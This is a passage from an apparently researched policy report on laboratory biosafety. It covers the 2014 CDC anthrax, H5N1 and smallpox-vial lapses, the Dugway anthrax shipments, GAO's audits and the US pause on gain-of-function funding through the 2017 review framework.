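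The tighter rules have lasted, although ministers replaced the 1981 regulations with broader ones. Their successor, the UK Government's *Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations 2002*, requires an employer to give 20 working days' notice, roughly the same period as before, and also to wait for HSE's acknowledgement. The Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens still prepares the list of hazard groups, according to HSE (2026).

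### Whether the law was coming anyway

Much of the case for stricter law predated Parker's illness. Cox had asked for powers in 1974, and Godber had expected them to follow in 1975. The 1974 Act provided the legal means. Jenkin reminded Ennals of two further warnings about laboratory safety, the Harrington report of 1975 and the Howie report of January 1978, which dealt with less dangerous pathogens. By the time Shooter reported, the advisory group had also decided to inspect jointly with HSE, though perhaps because of the accident.

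The planned closure of Bedson's laboratory and the end of natural smallpox matter less, because the argument for compulsory notification would have been just as good without smallpox. WHO was trying to cut the number of laboratories holding the virus to three or four worldwide, but that would have done nothing about Lassa fever, Marburg or rabies viruses, or about microbes that threatened only animals.

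There is better evidence that the death affected the timing. More than three years after Godber's report, the scheme was still voluntary, despite the two deaths in London. Five months after Parker fell ill, Ennals told MPs that a voluntary system could not continue. The minister who announced the new committee in 1981 said that the decision to create it followed the Shooter report.

European law would probably have made notification compulsory in Britain by the mid-1990s even if nobody had caught smallpox in Birmingham, so the accident brought the change forward by about 14 years at most. A 1990 European directive on biological agents at work required member states to use four hazard groups and to make employers give 30 days' notice, and the 1994 regulations met those requirements.

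## What went wrong at US government laboratories in 2014, and what did the agencies change?

In the summer of 2014, US health agencies uncovered three lapses with dangerous pathogens. At CDC in Atlanta, staff learned they might have breathed in anthrax spores from samples a colleague had believed were dead. Another CDC laboratory had sent a poultry research centre a sample of a milder virus contaminated with H5N1 bird flu. At NIH, near Washington, a scientist from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found smallpox virus in a cardboard box.

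Nobody fell ill, so the US reforms, unlike those in Britain after 1978, did not follow a death. CDC was also in an awkward position because it runs laboratories and shares enforcement of the select agent rules with the agriculture department.

### The anthrax samples

The anthrax accident began in CDC's Bioterrorism Rapid Response and Advanced Technology laboratory, which supports about 150 laboratories that would test samples after a biological attack. Its staff wanted to try using mass spectrometers to identify bacterial species by their protein patterns, which is faster and cheaper than the usual methods. The instruments were in BSL-2 laboratories, so the bacteria had to be killed before they left the BSL-3 room.

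According to CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Anthrax* (2014), the laboratory's supervisor asked another CDC team on 2 June for its method for killing bacteria. That team worked with *Brucella*, which does not form spores. They soaked the bacteria in ethanol and then in formic acid for ten minutes, added a solvent, spread a little of the liquid on a culture plate and waited 48 hours. If nothing grew, they treated the sample as dead. Anthrax bacteria do form spores, thick-walled dormant cells that can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells. A very fine filter can remove spores, but the *Brucella* team did not need one.

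On 5 June a relatively new scientist used the method on eight select agents, including anthrax. The *Brucella* team's written instructions did not cover the test for survivors, and after a telephone call the scientist understood that the plates needed 24 hours, not 48. A colleague wondered whether filtering would affect the instrument's readings, so they filtered half of each sample to compare the readings, not to remove spores.

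After 24 hours none of the 16 plates showed growth. On 6 June the scientist carried the samples to a BSL-2 room next door, and over the next week took material from them to two other BSL-2 laboratories. According to CDC's timeline of the accident, one of the steps that could have put spores into the air came on 6 June, when staff used a stream of nitrogen to blow loose flakes off a plate of dried sample. HealthDay's *CDC Lab Workers May Have Been Exposed to Anthrax* reports that workers in these laboratories were not wearing the right protective equipment because they thought the bacteria were dead.

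Staff discovered the error by chance. The scientist had meant to sterilise the culture plates on 6 June and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June the second scientist took them out and saw growth on the plate of unfiltered anthrax. CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the accident if the plates had been sterilised as planned.

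CDC took weeks to work out who had been near the samples. Staff had followed one another through secure doors without swiping their own cards, and nobody was clearly in charge of the response for the first week. Some scientists in nearby laboratories first learned of the accident when they saw colleagues closing and disinfecting rooms. CDC first estimated publicly that about 75 people might have been exposed, according to the Salisbury Post's *CDC lab workers might have been exposed to anthrax* (2014). In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told a House subcommittee on 16 July that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 staff. By 30 June it had decided that only about half of them could have been exposed, and told the others to stop taking the drugs. *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal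 agencies for Congress, gives a figure of up to 70. Nobody developed anthrax.

The danger was probably small. The plate that grew anthrax held material treated with the chemicals for ten minutes, but the samples that left the BSL-3 room had been treated for 24 hours. CDC and a state laboratory in Michigan later repeated the treatment and found that it killed all ordinary anthrax cells. But when CDC treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, four colonies still grew. CDC concluded that exposure was extremely unlikely but "not impossible". The Michigan laboratory tested only ordinary cells, so the most important result, for spores, came from CDC itself.

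### Warnings that CDC already had

CDC found that the main cause was the lack of a written plan reviewed by senior scientists. A reviewer could have caught several mistakes. The supervisor had asked for virulent strains in case harmless ones gave different readings, although the manufacturer states that the instrument cannot tell strains of the same species apart. Two published papers on preparing anthrax for this kind of instrument required a filter, and according to one of them, the formic acid method did not sterilise the bacteria.

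The same laboratory had made a similar mistake in 2006, when it sent vials of anthrax DNA to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California and to a private company's laboratory. Livermore found live bacteria in the vials. The Atlanta laboratory then added checks and required the principal investigator in charge to sign for every transfer of DNA from select agents. In 2014 the scientist knew that staff always filtered anthrax DNA, but assumed that protein samples were different because the *Brucella* method had no filter. The 2006 rule was still in force, but it applied only to DNA, so it did not prevent the 2014 accident.

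CDC had also investigated a similar accident in California. CDC's *Inadvertent Laboratory Exposure to Bacillus anthracis* describes how a contract laboratory heated anthrax bacteria to 60°C for two hours in March 2004. The laboratory saw no growth after 48 hours and shipped the liquid to the Children's Hospital Oakland Research Institute. Researchers there drew it into syringes on an open bench and injected ten mice on 28 May. All ten were dead within two days. On 4 June the researchers injected another 40 mice with the same liquid, and 39 died. They tested the liquid only after these deaths, and anthrax grew within a day.

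Twelve people had worked in the laboratory or with the animals. Eight took antibiotics and none fell ill. The heat may have killed the ordinary cells, but it had not killed the spores, and CDC later measured about two million live organisms per millilitre. The agency advised laboratories that prepare killed anthrax to test it before shipping, and laboratories that receive it to test it again several days before use. It said workers should assume the material was infectious until someone had confirmed it was dead.

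Ten years later, CDC's own staff did not follow that advice. The laboratories that received the samples in June 2014 had no procedure requiring written proof that the samples were dead. Afterwards, CDC promised that every sending laboratory would test its material and every receiving laboratory would check it again, much as CDC had advised others in 2004.

### H5N1 in a poultry laboratory

CDC's influenza laboratories grow flu viruses from around the world to track how they change. On 17 January 2014 a scientist infected separate cell cultures with a Hong Kong strain of H9N2, which causes mild disease in poultry, and with two H5N1 strains from Vietnam that are highly virulent in people. H5N1 contaminated the H9N2 culture.

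The scientist described spending 30 minutes on the H9N2, 30 minutes disinfecting the cabinet and 30 minutes on the two H5N1 strains. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) compared this account with the laboratory's access records, which showed only 51 minutes between the scientist's last visit to the freezer and signing out, including a shower and a change of clothes. The scientist admitted to having rushed to get to a noon meeting. The order described also would not explain how H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture, since the scientist would already have finished with it. The investigators thought it more likely that the scientist had handled the viruses together, or had handled the H5N1 first and not disinfected properly.

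They could not be sure, because the scientist had kept no notes and the laboratory had no approved written procedure for keeping flu strains apart. Staff were also under pressure to produce data for a WHO vaccine meeting in February. CDC usually supplies 50 to 75 per cent of the data for these meetings.

On 12 March CDC sent some of the H9N2 to the agriculture department's Southeast Poultry Research Laboratory in Athens, Georgia, for a vaccine study in chickens. The chickens died, though H9N2 should not have killed them. On 23 May the poultry laboratory told CDC that the sample contained H5N1, and CDC confirmed it the same day. According to CDC's *Timeline for Influenza H5N1 Incident*, the poultry laboratory destroyed its stocks of the virus.

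It then took CDC 47 days to report the error to the select agent programme:

- On 23 May the leader of the team that had sent the sample told no one higher up.
- Until 23 June a second CDC team went on using the contaminated virus. Its leader then asked about some odd results, and the first team's leader told the branch chief what had happened.
- On 2 July the director of the influenza division learned of the shipment.
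- On 9 July, after a meeting of everyone involved, the division reported the incident. CDC's senior leaders learned of it the same day.

Two days later, Frieden announced the error and said he had known about it for only 48 hours, according to CIDRAP's *More problems shutter CDC labs, prompt review*.

CDC thought the team leader should have used sound judgement and reported the contamination at once, whatever the rules required. The rules were unclear, however. Registered laboratories had to report the theft, loss or release of a select agent, but the official guidance did not list an unauthorised transfer as a release. The team leader reasoned that there had been no release, because the virus had stayed in high-containment rooms throughout. The transfers still broke the regulations, which require advance permission to send a select agent to another institution. CDC also found that its internal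 select agent office had only four people for its entire main campus.

The H5N1 error was hardly a laboratory escape in the strict sense, since every laboratory that handled the virus had the required containment. Containment was weakest in transit, when a commercial courier carried the virus overnight in packaging that had to pass less stringent durability tests than the packaging required for H5N1.

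### The smallpox vials

On 1 July 2014, an FDA scientist found 12 cardboard boxes that did not belong to him while clearing a shared cold room on the NIH campus before his laboratory moved. FDA (2016) reports that they held 327 sealed glass vials with labels dated from 1946 to 1964. Six vials were labeled as smallpox, two of them as variola minor. Tests at CDC found live virus in two of the six, according to Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH*.

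Nobody knows who made the vials or put them there. The building dates only from 1968, so they must have come from somewhere else. NIH's vaccine regulators worked there until 1972, when they became part of FDA, and several FDA laboratories later shared the cold room, with no one responsible for all its contents. By then only the two official repositories, one of them at CDC, were supposed to hold smallpox virus. FDA had not searched all its storage rooms when smallpox was eradicated, or when the select agent programme took effect in 2003.

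Staff handled the discovery badly too. About five hours passed before anyone called the NIH official responsible for select agents. An FDA manager then carried all 12 boxes, inside a larger one, to another building alone and by hand. One vial had lost its seal, but its label suggested it held harmless tissue. CDC destroyed the smallpox vials on 24 February 2015 while WHO officials watched.

Registration could not have prevented this because, like the British duty to notify, it depends on a laboratory knowing what it holds. The FDA responded with a full search of its storage rooms and, from January 2016, new staff rules. Scientists who leave must hand over or destroy their hazardous samples, and each storage unit must have a named person responsible for it and a current electronic inventory. The FDA planned unannounced audits to check compliance.

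### What the agencies did

The measures below are in order of date. Only some of them bound laboratories outside the agency that adopted them.

| Measure | Who had to follow it | Force and duration |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of the anthrax laboratory to select agent work, June 2014 | That laboratory | Backed by agriculture department inspectors; due to end once the laboratory met set conditions |
| Moratorium on moving material out of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, July 2014 | All CDC laboratories at those levels | CDC policy; temporary from the start |
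| Director of laboratory safety, with internal and outside advisory groups, by August 2014 | CDC | CDC policy, with no end date |
| FDA rules on stored samples, January 2016 | FDA staff | FDA policy, with no end date |
| New select agent regulations covering inactivation, January 2017 | Every registered laboratory | Law |
| Federal guidance on inactivation, March 2017 | Registered laboratories, as advice | Advisory |
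| "Inactivation failure" as a category on the official incident form, November 2017 | Every registered laboratory that reports an incident | Part of a legal duty to report |
| Appendix on inactivation in the national biosafety manual, November 2020 | Any laboratory, as advice | Advisory |

The moratorium was the most drastic of these. From 11 July no biological material could leave any CDC laboratory at BSL-3 or BSL-4, even for another room on the same campus. Frieden put a working group in charge of lifting the ban one laboratory at a time, once each had corrected its procedures. The ban was still in force on 15 August (CDC, 2014). In September the agency was trying to resume work in the closed laboratories, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's news report *Surveillance, diagnostics unaffected by lab closures* (2014). By December staff were moving samples out of a BSL-4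 laboratory. The moratorium ended because CDC had designed it to be temporary.

For the longer term, CDC created the post of director of laboratory safety, responsible for safety across the agency, and appointed Michael Bell on an interim basis. The director was to enforce a requirement that new work with select agents be formally approved, as the anthrax experiment had never been. A group of outside scientists would advise CDC. The agency also promised that its inspectors would press laboratories elsewhere in the country to use proven inactivation methods. In October 2014 the US government halted funding for some gain-of-function research, although none of the three lapses had involved gain-of-function work.

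The main outside check came from the agriculture department, whose inspectors spent two weeks investigating the anthrax accident. They found problems that CDC had not mentioned, including expired disinfectant and keys left in refrigerators that held anthrax (Begley and Morgan, 2014, *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling*, Reuters). The department could also reinforce the closure of a CDC laboratory, as it did on 8 July. This oversight was more independent than any that Bedson's department faced from its university committee. But the H5N1 error involved one of the agriculture department's own laboratories, which had given no sign that it planned to report the virus either.

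CDC reported that it had done most of what the reviews asked. According to HSToday, a trade publication, it had told auditors by November 2015 that it had carried out 91 recommendations. FDA reported carrying out six, and the Defense Department, which was responding to its own accident, reported one. The auditors objected that some CDC and Defense Department plans had no deadlines. These self-reported totals also don't measure whether fewer live samples left the laboratories.

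### Ebola in Atlanta and anthrax from Utah

CDC made another mistake in December 2014, five months after the moratorium began. Scientists in a BSL-4 laboratory mixed up live Ebola samples with ones they had inactivated for analysis elsewhere, so live samples went to a laboratory at a lower biosafety level. According to GAO, nobody caught Ebola.

The Ebola error happened because someone picked up the wrong tube, so a better method of killing the virus would not have prevented it. The natural safeguard against such a mistake is a second test in the receiving laboratory, which CDC had promised in July. The error is therefore the clearest evidence that CDC's internal reforms had not yet solved the problem they were meant to solve.

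In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered a much larger failure at Dugway Proving Ground, an army site in Utah. Staff there irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them out for research on detecting biological attacks. GAO counted 575 shipments of incompletely killed anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors around the world between 2004 and 2015. A researcher at the site said a turntable in the equipment had stopped working, a motor had broken and staff had misplaced the strips that measure the radiation dose.

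The army's investigators could not identify a single cause, but concluded that senior managers had "allowed a culture of complacency to flourish at the facility". An earlier Defense Department review, summarised in CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, recommended that all the department's laboratories that work with spore-forming organisms use common methods, work out the radiation dose needed for each strain of anthrax, and count the spores as accurately as possible before irradiating them.

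The Dugway failures began ten years before the CDC reforms, and a different department was responsible, so they are weak evidence that CDC's changes to its own laboratories failed. They are stronger evidence that CDC fell short on its promise to tighten practice nationally, because Dugway was still shipping live anthrax in 2015, months after CDC had promised to press other laboratories about inactivation.

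### What the auditors found

Two weeks before the discovery at Dugway, a House committee asked GAO to study inactivation, according to a hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2016). The CDC accidents are therefore more likely than Dugway to have prompted the request. One speaker at the hearing complained that regulators and researchers had long overlooked failed inactivation.

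When GAO asked the select agent programme how many times inactivation had failed between 2003 and 2015, officials listed ten cases. GAO then searched the programme's own database and found 11 more. It grouped the 21 cases by pathogen, method and cause:

- Eight involved anthrax, the pathogen that experts described as among the hardest to kill.
- Fifteen involved chemical methods alone.
- Six came from problems with the method itself, as when a private laboratory in 2010 borrowed another's procedure for a virus that causes brain inflammation and did not check that it worked. CDC's anthrax laboratory did much the same in 2014.
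- Eleven happened in federal laboratories.

None of the 21 incidents led to an infection. Nobody knows how many times laboratories inactivate pathogens, so the failure rate cannot be calculated.

The true number of failures is also unknown, and GAO gave three reasons. The reporting forms had no place to mark a failed inactivation. Laboratories had to report to a federal agency only accidents involving select agents or genetically modified pathogens, and there was no agreed definition of inactivation. GAO learned of one case, involving tuberculosis bacteria, that nobody outside the laboratory had known about because no rule required a report.

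GAO was more critical of the programme's enforcement. The programme had referred failures at various laboratories for further investigation, which can lead to penalties, but it had not referred two 2014 incidents at the health department, which includes CDC. These appear to be CDC's anthrax and Ebola accidents, the only 2014 cases from federal laboratories on GAO's list. GAO found no consistent written criteria for referrals, which makes it hard to tell whether officials were lenient or just disorganised. It did not accuse them of protecting colleagues, but CDC is one of the programme's two enforcers, so even an honest oversight looks bad. GAO also described federal oversight of high-containment laboratories as fragmented and reliant on self-policing.

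Another GAO report that March, also titled *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), had found similar gaps in a review of internal policies at eight departments and 15 agencies. Policies at five of the departments and nine of the agencies lacked at least one of six basic elements, such as training, inspections or a requirement to report incidents. The 2014 accidents had not prompted every agency to check its rules thoroughly.

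### The change in the select agent rules

CDC and the agriculture department proposed new select agent regulations in January 2016 and issued the final version a year later. They defined inactivation and what counts as a validated method, and GAO judged the definitions clear. Compliance guidance followed in March 2017. In September the programme set out written criteria for when to refer violations for enforcement, and it completed the matching procedures in 2018. By November 2020 GAO had marked all its recommendations as implemented.

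The new rules did more than any of CDC's internal reforms because they were law and applied to every institution registered to hold select agents, 286 of them in May 2016. They were still in place in 2020, when CDC and NIH put a consistent definition into their biosafety manual. Inspection remained weaker because CDC was still one of the two agencies in charge, even though its own laboratories had caused some of the problems. Most laboratories have outside inspectors, and the agriculture department's role reduces CDC's conflict of interest but does not remove it.

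The accidents at CDC and Dugway are the best explanation for the inactivation requirements. Of the 21 failures that GAO identified, 15 happened between 2004 and 2012, but regulators defined inactivation only after the accidents had become public. It is hard to say how much was due to CDC's mistakes and how much to the far larger number of shipments from Dugway. Some change to the rules was coming anyway, because the law requires the select agent programme to review its list of pathogens at least every two years, and officials made the proposal as part of that review.

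The rules also did not close every gap GAO had described. They cover only select agents, so a failure like the one with tuberculosis bacteria can still go unreported if the microbe is neither a select agent nor genetically modified. In 2016 GAO noted that the United States had no national strategy for overseeing high-containment laboratories and no single body responsible for one.

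## Why did the 2014 mishaps halt funding for a different kind of research?

On 17 October 2014, three months after the CDC's director testified to Congress about the anthrax accident, the US government stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research. The pause applied to research on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. None of that summer's three lapses had come from such research, so the pause would not have prevented them.

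The mishaps affected a dispute, running since 2011, over whether scientists should deliberately make flu viruses more contagious. Critics could describe how bad an escape would be, but they had less evidence of how likely one was. Then CDC, one of the most respected laboratories in the country, made two serious errors within months.

### The ferret studies and the 2012 moratorium

H5N1 bird flu does not pass easily between people, but it kills many of those who catch it from birds. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimated fatality rate of about 60 per cent. In 2011 news emerged that two groups had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands engineered changes into a bird flu virus.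 Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin-Madison worked with a hybrid, an H1N1 flu virus carrying the H5 surface protein. Both groups had NIH funding.

A few mutations were enough, according to *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee that advises the US government on research that others could misuse.

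At first the argument was about whether journals should publish the results, because a description of how to make H5N1 contagious might help a terrorist. The board reviewed revised manuscripts in a closed session on 29 and 30 March 2012 (NSABB, 2012), and *Science* and *Nature* published the papers that June. The other worry was that the virus might escape by accident.

Flu researchers had meanwhile suspended this kind of H5N1 work themselves. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. In January 2013 the lead researchers announced its end in a letter to both journals. According to the press round-up in KFF's *Voluntary Moratorium On H5N1 Research Ends; Fate Of U.S.-Funded Research Unknown*, they wrote that the break had given them time to explain the benefits of the work and decide how to reduce the risks. They promised to work only at the most secure sites, in countries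 that had agreed to the research.

In the United States, CDC and NIH also issued new biosafety guidelines for dangerous bird flu strains. In February 2013 the health department began requiring an extra review before funding any project likely to produce an H5N1 virus that spreads through the air between mammals. It later extended the requirement to H7N9, another bird flu. Controversy alone had therefore led the United States to add a funding check on the ferret experiments more than a year before the CDC accidents.

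### The scientists for and against

The 2014 lapses revived the dispute. In July Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and other critics formed the Cambridge Working Group. They pointed to the smallpox, anthrax and bird flu incidents and called on scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic viruses until the risks had been properly assessed. Paul Duprex, a microbiologist at Boston University, and other supporters of the research formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, which held that laboratories could do such work safely.

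Lipsitch and Duprex both addressed the advisory board on 22 October, five days after the pause began. NSABB (2014) gives the steps of Lipsitch's calculation, which treats risk as probability multiplied by consequence:

1. From CDC's accident data, he put the chance that a BSL-3 laboratory infects one of its own staff at 0.2 per cent a year, or one infection in 500 years of work.
2. Models suggested a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infection with a flu-like virus would spread.
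3. Multiplying these gives a chance of a pandemic between 1 in 10,000 and about 1 in 1,000 for each year that one laboratory does the research.
4. A flu pandemic might infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's 7 billion people, and between 1 per cent (for a much weakened H5N1) and 60 per cent of them might die.

The board's minutes give the resulting death toll as 2 million to 140 million, but the figures listed there imply about 17 million to 1.6 billion. Combining the corrected range with the odds in step 3 gives an average of 1,700 to well over a million deaths per laboratory-year. That range is too wide to settle much, though even an average of 1,700 deaths a year is a lot for one laboratory's research.

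The inputs could be wrong in either direction. Lipsitch thought CDC's data missed some infections and counted too many laboratory-years, so the true infection rate would be higher. Vaccinated staff, preventive drugs and stricter versions of BSL-3 would lower it. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a virus that gains the ability to spread will also become less deadly.

Duprex objected to the term "gain of function". He argued that much ordinary virology gives a virus some new function, including the work that led to the measles vaccine. He said the flu experiments had shown how bird viruses adapt to mammals and had given public health officials better information for surveillance. He also noted that the research had not caused a catastrophe. This is weak evidence of safety, because by Lipsitch's estimate a handful of laboratories would most likely work for decades without starting a pandemic.

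Lipsitch wanted funders to compare two sets of flu projects, one that included gain-of-function experiments and one that spent the same money on surveillance, universal vaccines and safer laboratory methods. The safer methods included tests on defective viruses and comparisons of natural bird and human strains. He did not claim that gain-of-function research was useless, and he conceded that the safer methods might not answer the same questions.

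### How the mishaps changed the official view

The government first responded to the lapses by focusing on how laboratories handled pathogens. According to its *Ensuring Biosafety and Biosecurity in U.S. Laboratories* (2014), the White House sent agencies a memo on 19 August urging them to address the underlying causes of the incidents and strengthen safety at federal facilities. In September the government published a policy on research that others could misuse. The science journalist Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, found it odd that the policy left out gain-of-function work. It did cover experiments that make a listed pathogen more transmissible, but the list included dangerous bird flu and not the SARS and MERS viruses.

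In October, officials turned from how laboratories handle pathogens to which experiments the government should fund. The U.S. Government (2014) said it had to weigh the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research "in the context of recent U.S. biosafety incidents". NIH's notice to grant applicants, *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), stated more bluntly that the series of incidents "has caused the federal government to re-assess the risk/benefit calculus" for funding some of these experiments.

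Neither document explains why the mishaps led to the pause, but an official came close at the October board meeting. When a board member asked why the pause singled out influenza, SARS and MERS, Andrew Hebbeler of the White House science office replied that the recent incidents had led officials to concentrate on pathogens that had the highest pandemic potential and could spread by aerosol. Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, so a mistake with it mostly endangers the people in the building, while the same mistake with an airborne virus that people have no immunity to could endanger everyone. The lapses had raised the government's estimate of how often careful laboratories make mistakes, and this mattered most for research in which a single mistake could do the most harm.

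The board's working group later acknowledged that the incidents "did not involve GOF studies per se" but had raised broader concerns about safety. The Congressional Research Service calls them "contemporaneous but unrelated" to the flu studies. CIDRAP's news report on the end of the pause does not mention the incidents and attributes the pause to the H5N1 research alone.

The timing suggests that both the dispute over the ferret studies and the CDC accidents mattered. The dispute had led to a voluntary halt and an extra review, but in nearly three years it had not led the government to stop funding the research. The government did so three months after the accidents. Without the dispute, however, officials would have had no obvious reason to respond to incompletely killed anthrax by stopping flu experiments.

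The board's chairman, Samuel Stanley, told its October meeting that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed why scientists need to study dangerous pathogens.

### What the pause covered and left out

The government withheld new funding from projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. NIH also applied this to continuation payments, so projects already under way could lose their next instalment. It handled current awards case by case and sometimes steered researchers towards experiments outside the pause. It still accepted applications for paused work, and reviewers were not to mark them down for proposing it.

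The pause left out a good deal:

- Scientists could still study and test natural strains, unless they expected the tests to make the virus more dangerous.
- All other pathogens were exempt, although officials said they might add some later.
- Privately funded research was exempt too. The government only encouraged other researchers to stop voluntarily.
- The head of a funding agency could make an exception for research "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

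The pause was a binding rule by this report's definition because it was a condition of federal funding. It was explicitly temporary, to last until the government adopted a new policy.

The phrase "reasonably anticipated" meant that officials had to guess an experiment's result in advance. The best-known dispute concerns a 2014 NIH grant to the EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers on the project took spike proteins, which viruses use to attach to cells, from eight coronaviruses and put them into another bat coronavirus. They found that the modified viruses could infect human cells.

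In 2016 NIH managers referred further experiments proposed under the grant to an internal committee that decided what fell under the pause. U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group, obtained emails about the referral and reported on them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. NIH concluded that the project did not meet the criteria for the pause. The project's defenders argue that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced its ability to spread. Critics reply that the pause should have covered the project.

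### How many projects stopped

Published counts of the projects affected by the pause differ. In October 2014, NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, naming projects it thought the pause covered. The National Academies' *Potential Risks and Benefits of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) also gives 18 as the initial number. When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins told reporters that it had stopped 21 projects and that 10 of them later received exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

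The two counts probably belong to different dates. By December 2014 NIH had exempted seven projects, five on MERS in mice and two on flu. TheBlaze (2017) breaks the final ten exemptions down into five on MERS and five on flu. The later count has three more stopped projects than the earlier one, and three more exemptions, which were all for flu. NIH may therefore have added three flu projects to the list after October 2014 and later released three. On either count, 11 projects stayed stopped.

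The MERS exemptions came quickly. MERS does not readily infect ordinary mice, so the scientists were adapting the virus to sicken them, which would let them test vaccines and drugs. At a public meeting in December 2014 they argued that the changes would make the virus worse for mice but probably not for people. KRCU's *NIH Allows Restart Of MERS Research That Had Been Questioned* (2014) reports that Thomas Inglesby of the UPMC Center for Health Security, a prominent critic of the ferret studies, agreed, and that the researchers learned the day after the meeting that they could resume. They had defended the work as harmless and said little about its urgency. Their argument suggests that officials had made the original definition too broad.

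Fouchier received stop-work orders in October and did not apply for an exemption. Instead he asked the government to define the experiments of concern more precisely, so that he could carry on with the rest.

### A one-year review that took three

The government planned to finish its review and adopt a new policy in less than a year. The dates for most of the steps come from Hebbeler's slides for the board, *U.S. Government Policy Regarding Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research*.

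| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First public symposium at the National Academies | December 2014 | 15–16 December 2014 |
| Board discusses the results of the risk and benefit analysis | June 2015 | 7–8 January 2016 |
| Second symposium, on the board's draft advice | July 2015 | 10–11 March 2016 |
| Board settles its recommendations | August 2015 | 24 May 2016 |
| New policy adopted and pause lifted | Before 17 October 2015 | 19 December 2017 |

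The analysis caused some of the delay. The board took until May 2015 to decide what the analysis should cover, and NIH then commissioned it from Gryphon Scientific, a Maryland consulting firm, which took eight months and produced about 1,000 pages. The firm's *Assessing the Risks and Benefits of Conducting Research on Pathogens* (2016) lists four parts: the risk of accidents, the risk of deliberate acts against a laboratory, the risk that someone would misuse published information, and the benefits.

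Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, told the board that the analysis aimed to measure how much the risk changes when a laboratory works with a modified virus instead of the natural one. NIH had also asked for the absolute risk of an accident, but too much of the necessary data did not exist. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, report that the United States had no complete record of laboratory accidents or near misses, and apparently not even a reliable count of its high-containment laboratories.

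The clearest finding on accidents was that human error accounts for most of the risk. Most plausible routes to an infection begin with a mistake, such as a spill or a needlestick. People also fail more often than machines. In the scenarios where virus escapes through the air, the firm estimated that someone would mishandle an airflow alarm about 30 times as often as the exhaust fan would fail. A worker who does not report an exposure promptly can also allow one infection to become many.

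Even these numbers depend mostly on error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power. The firm found only one source of error rates from something like a biological laboratory, a study of bites suffered by veterinary technicians in Minnesota. A pipetting error may not be much like a pilot's error, so the ranking of people above machines is more trustworthy than the factor of 30.

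The lack of an absolute figure limited what the analysis could decide. A relative estimate can show that an altered virus is, say, ten times as risky as the natural one, but without a figure for the natural virus it cannot show whether that risk is acceptable. Ritterson and Casagrande write that this left the question of an acceptable baseline unresolved and distracted from the policy debate. Fouchier had told NPR in December 2014 that whatever the numbers were, "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

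### What the advisory board recommended

The board's working group decided that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed more oversight. It called this subset "gain-of-function research of concern" and defined it as research that results in a pathogen that would probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It found that existing policies did not cover all such research, and that some studies should not go ahead because their benefits could not justify the risks.

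The draft's main recommendation was an extra review, by experts from several fields, before the government funded any of this work. It also recommended that a public advisory body keep the policy under examination. It asked the government to consider ways to oversee all such research in the United States or by American companies, whoever paid for it, and to consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents. The full board adopted the draft unanimously on 24 May 2016 with minor edits, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB finalizes GOF guidance; White House to weigh in*.

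### The 2017 guidance and framework

The White House science office published its response on 9 January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. It described the kind of review a department should set up, and any department that set one up could fund the research again. Departments were not required to act, and only the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, produced a review process, eleven months later.

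NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, the day the department issued its framework. The framework covers "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines a potential pandemic pathogen as one that is probably both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, which is similar to the board's definition of research of concern. "Enhanced" means that someone has increased one or both of those properties.

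A department-level panel reviews such projects before NIH funds them. There are eight criteria, which Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) sets out:

1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential risks, compared with the potential benefits to society, are justified.
4. No feasible and less risky method would answer the same question.
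5. The researchers have shown that they can do the work safely and securely.
6. They are expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. Federal oversight will continue during the project.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The framework applied to any pathogen, not just the three kinds of virus the pause had covered, so a project to make Ebola airborne would now need review. But it covered fewer experiments on those three. The pause had applied to any experiment likely to make them more harmful or more transmissible. The framework did not cover such an experiment if the virus lacked pandemic potential and the result was not both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The framework also replaced the health department's earlier review for H5N1 and H7N9.

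Collins played down the change, telling reporters that NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these studies during the pause and that the framework was "just a way of regularizing the process".

### What the pause cost

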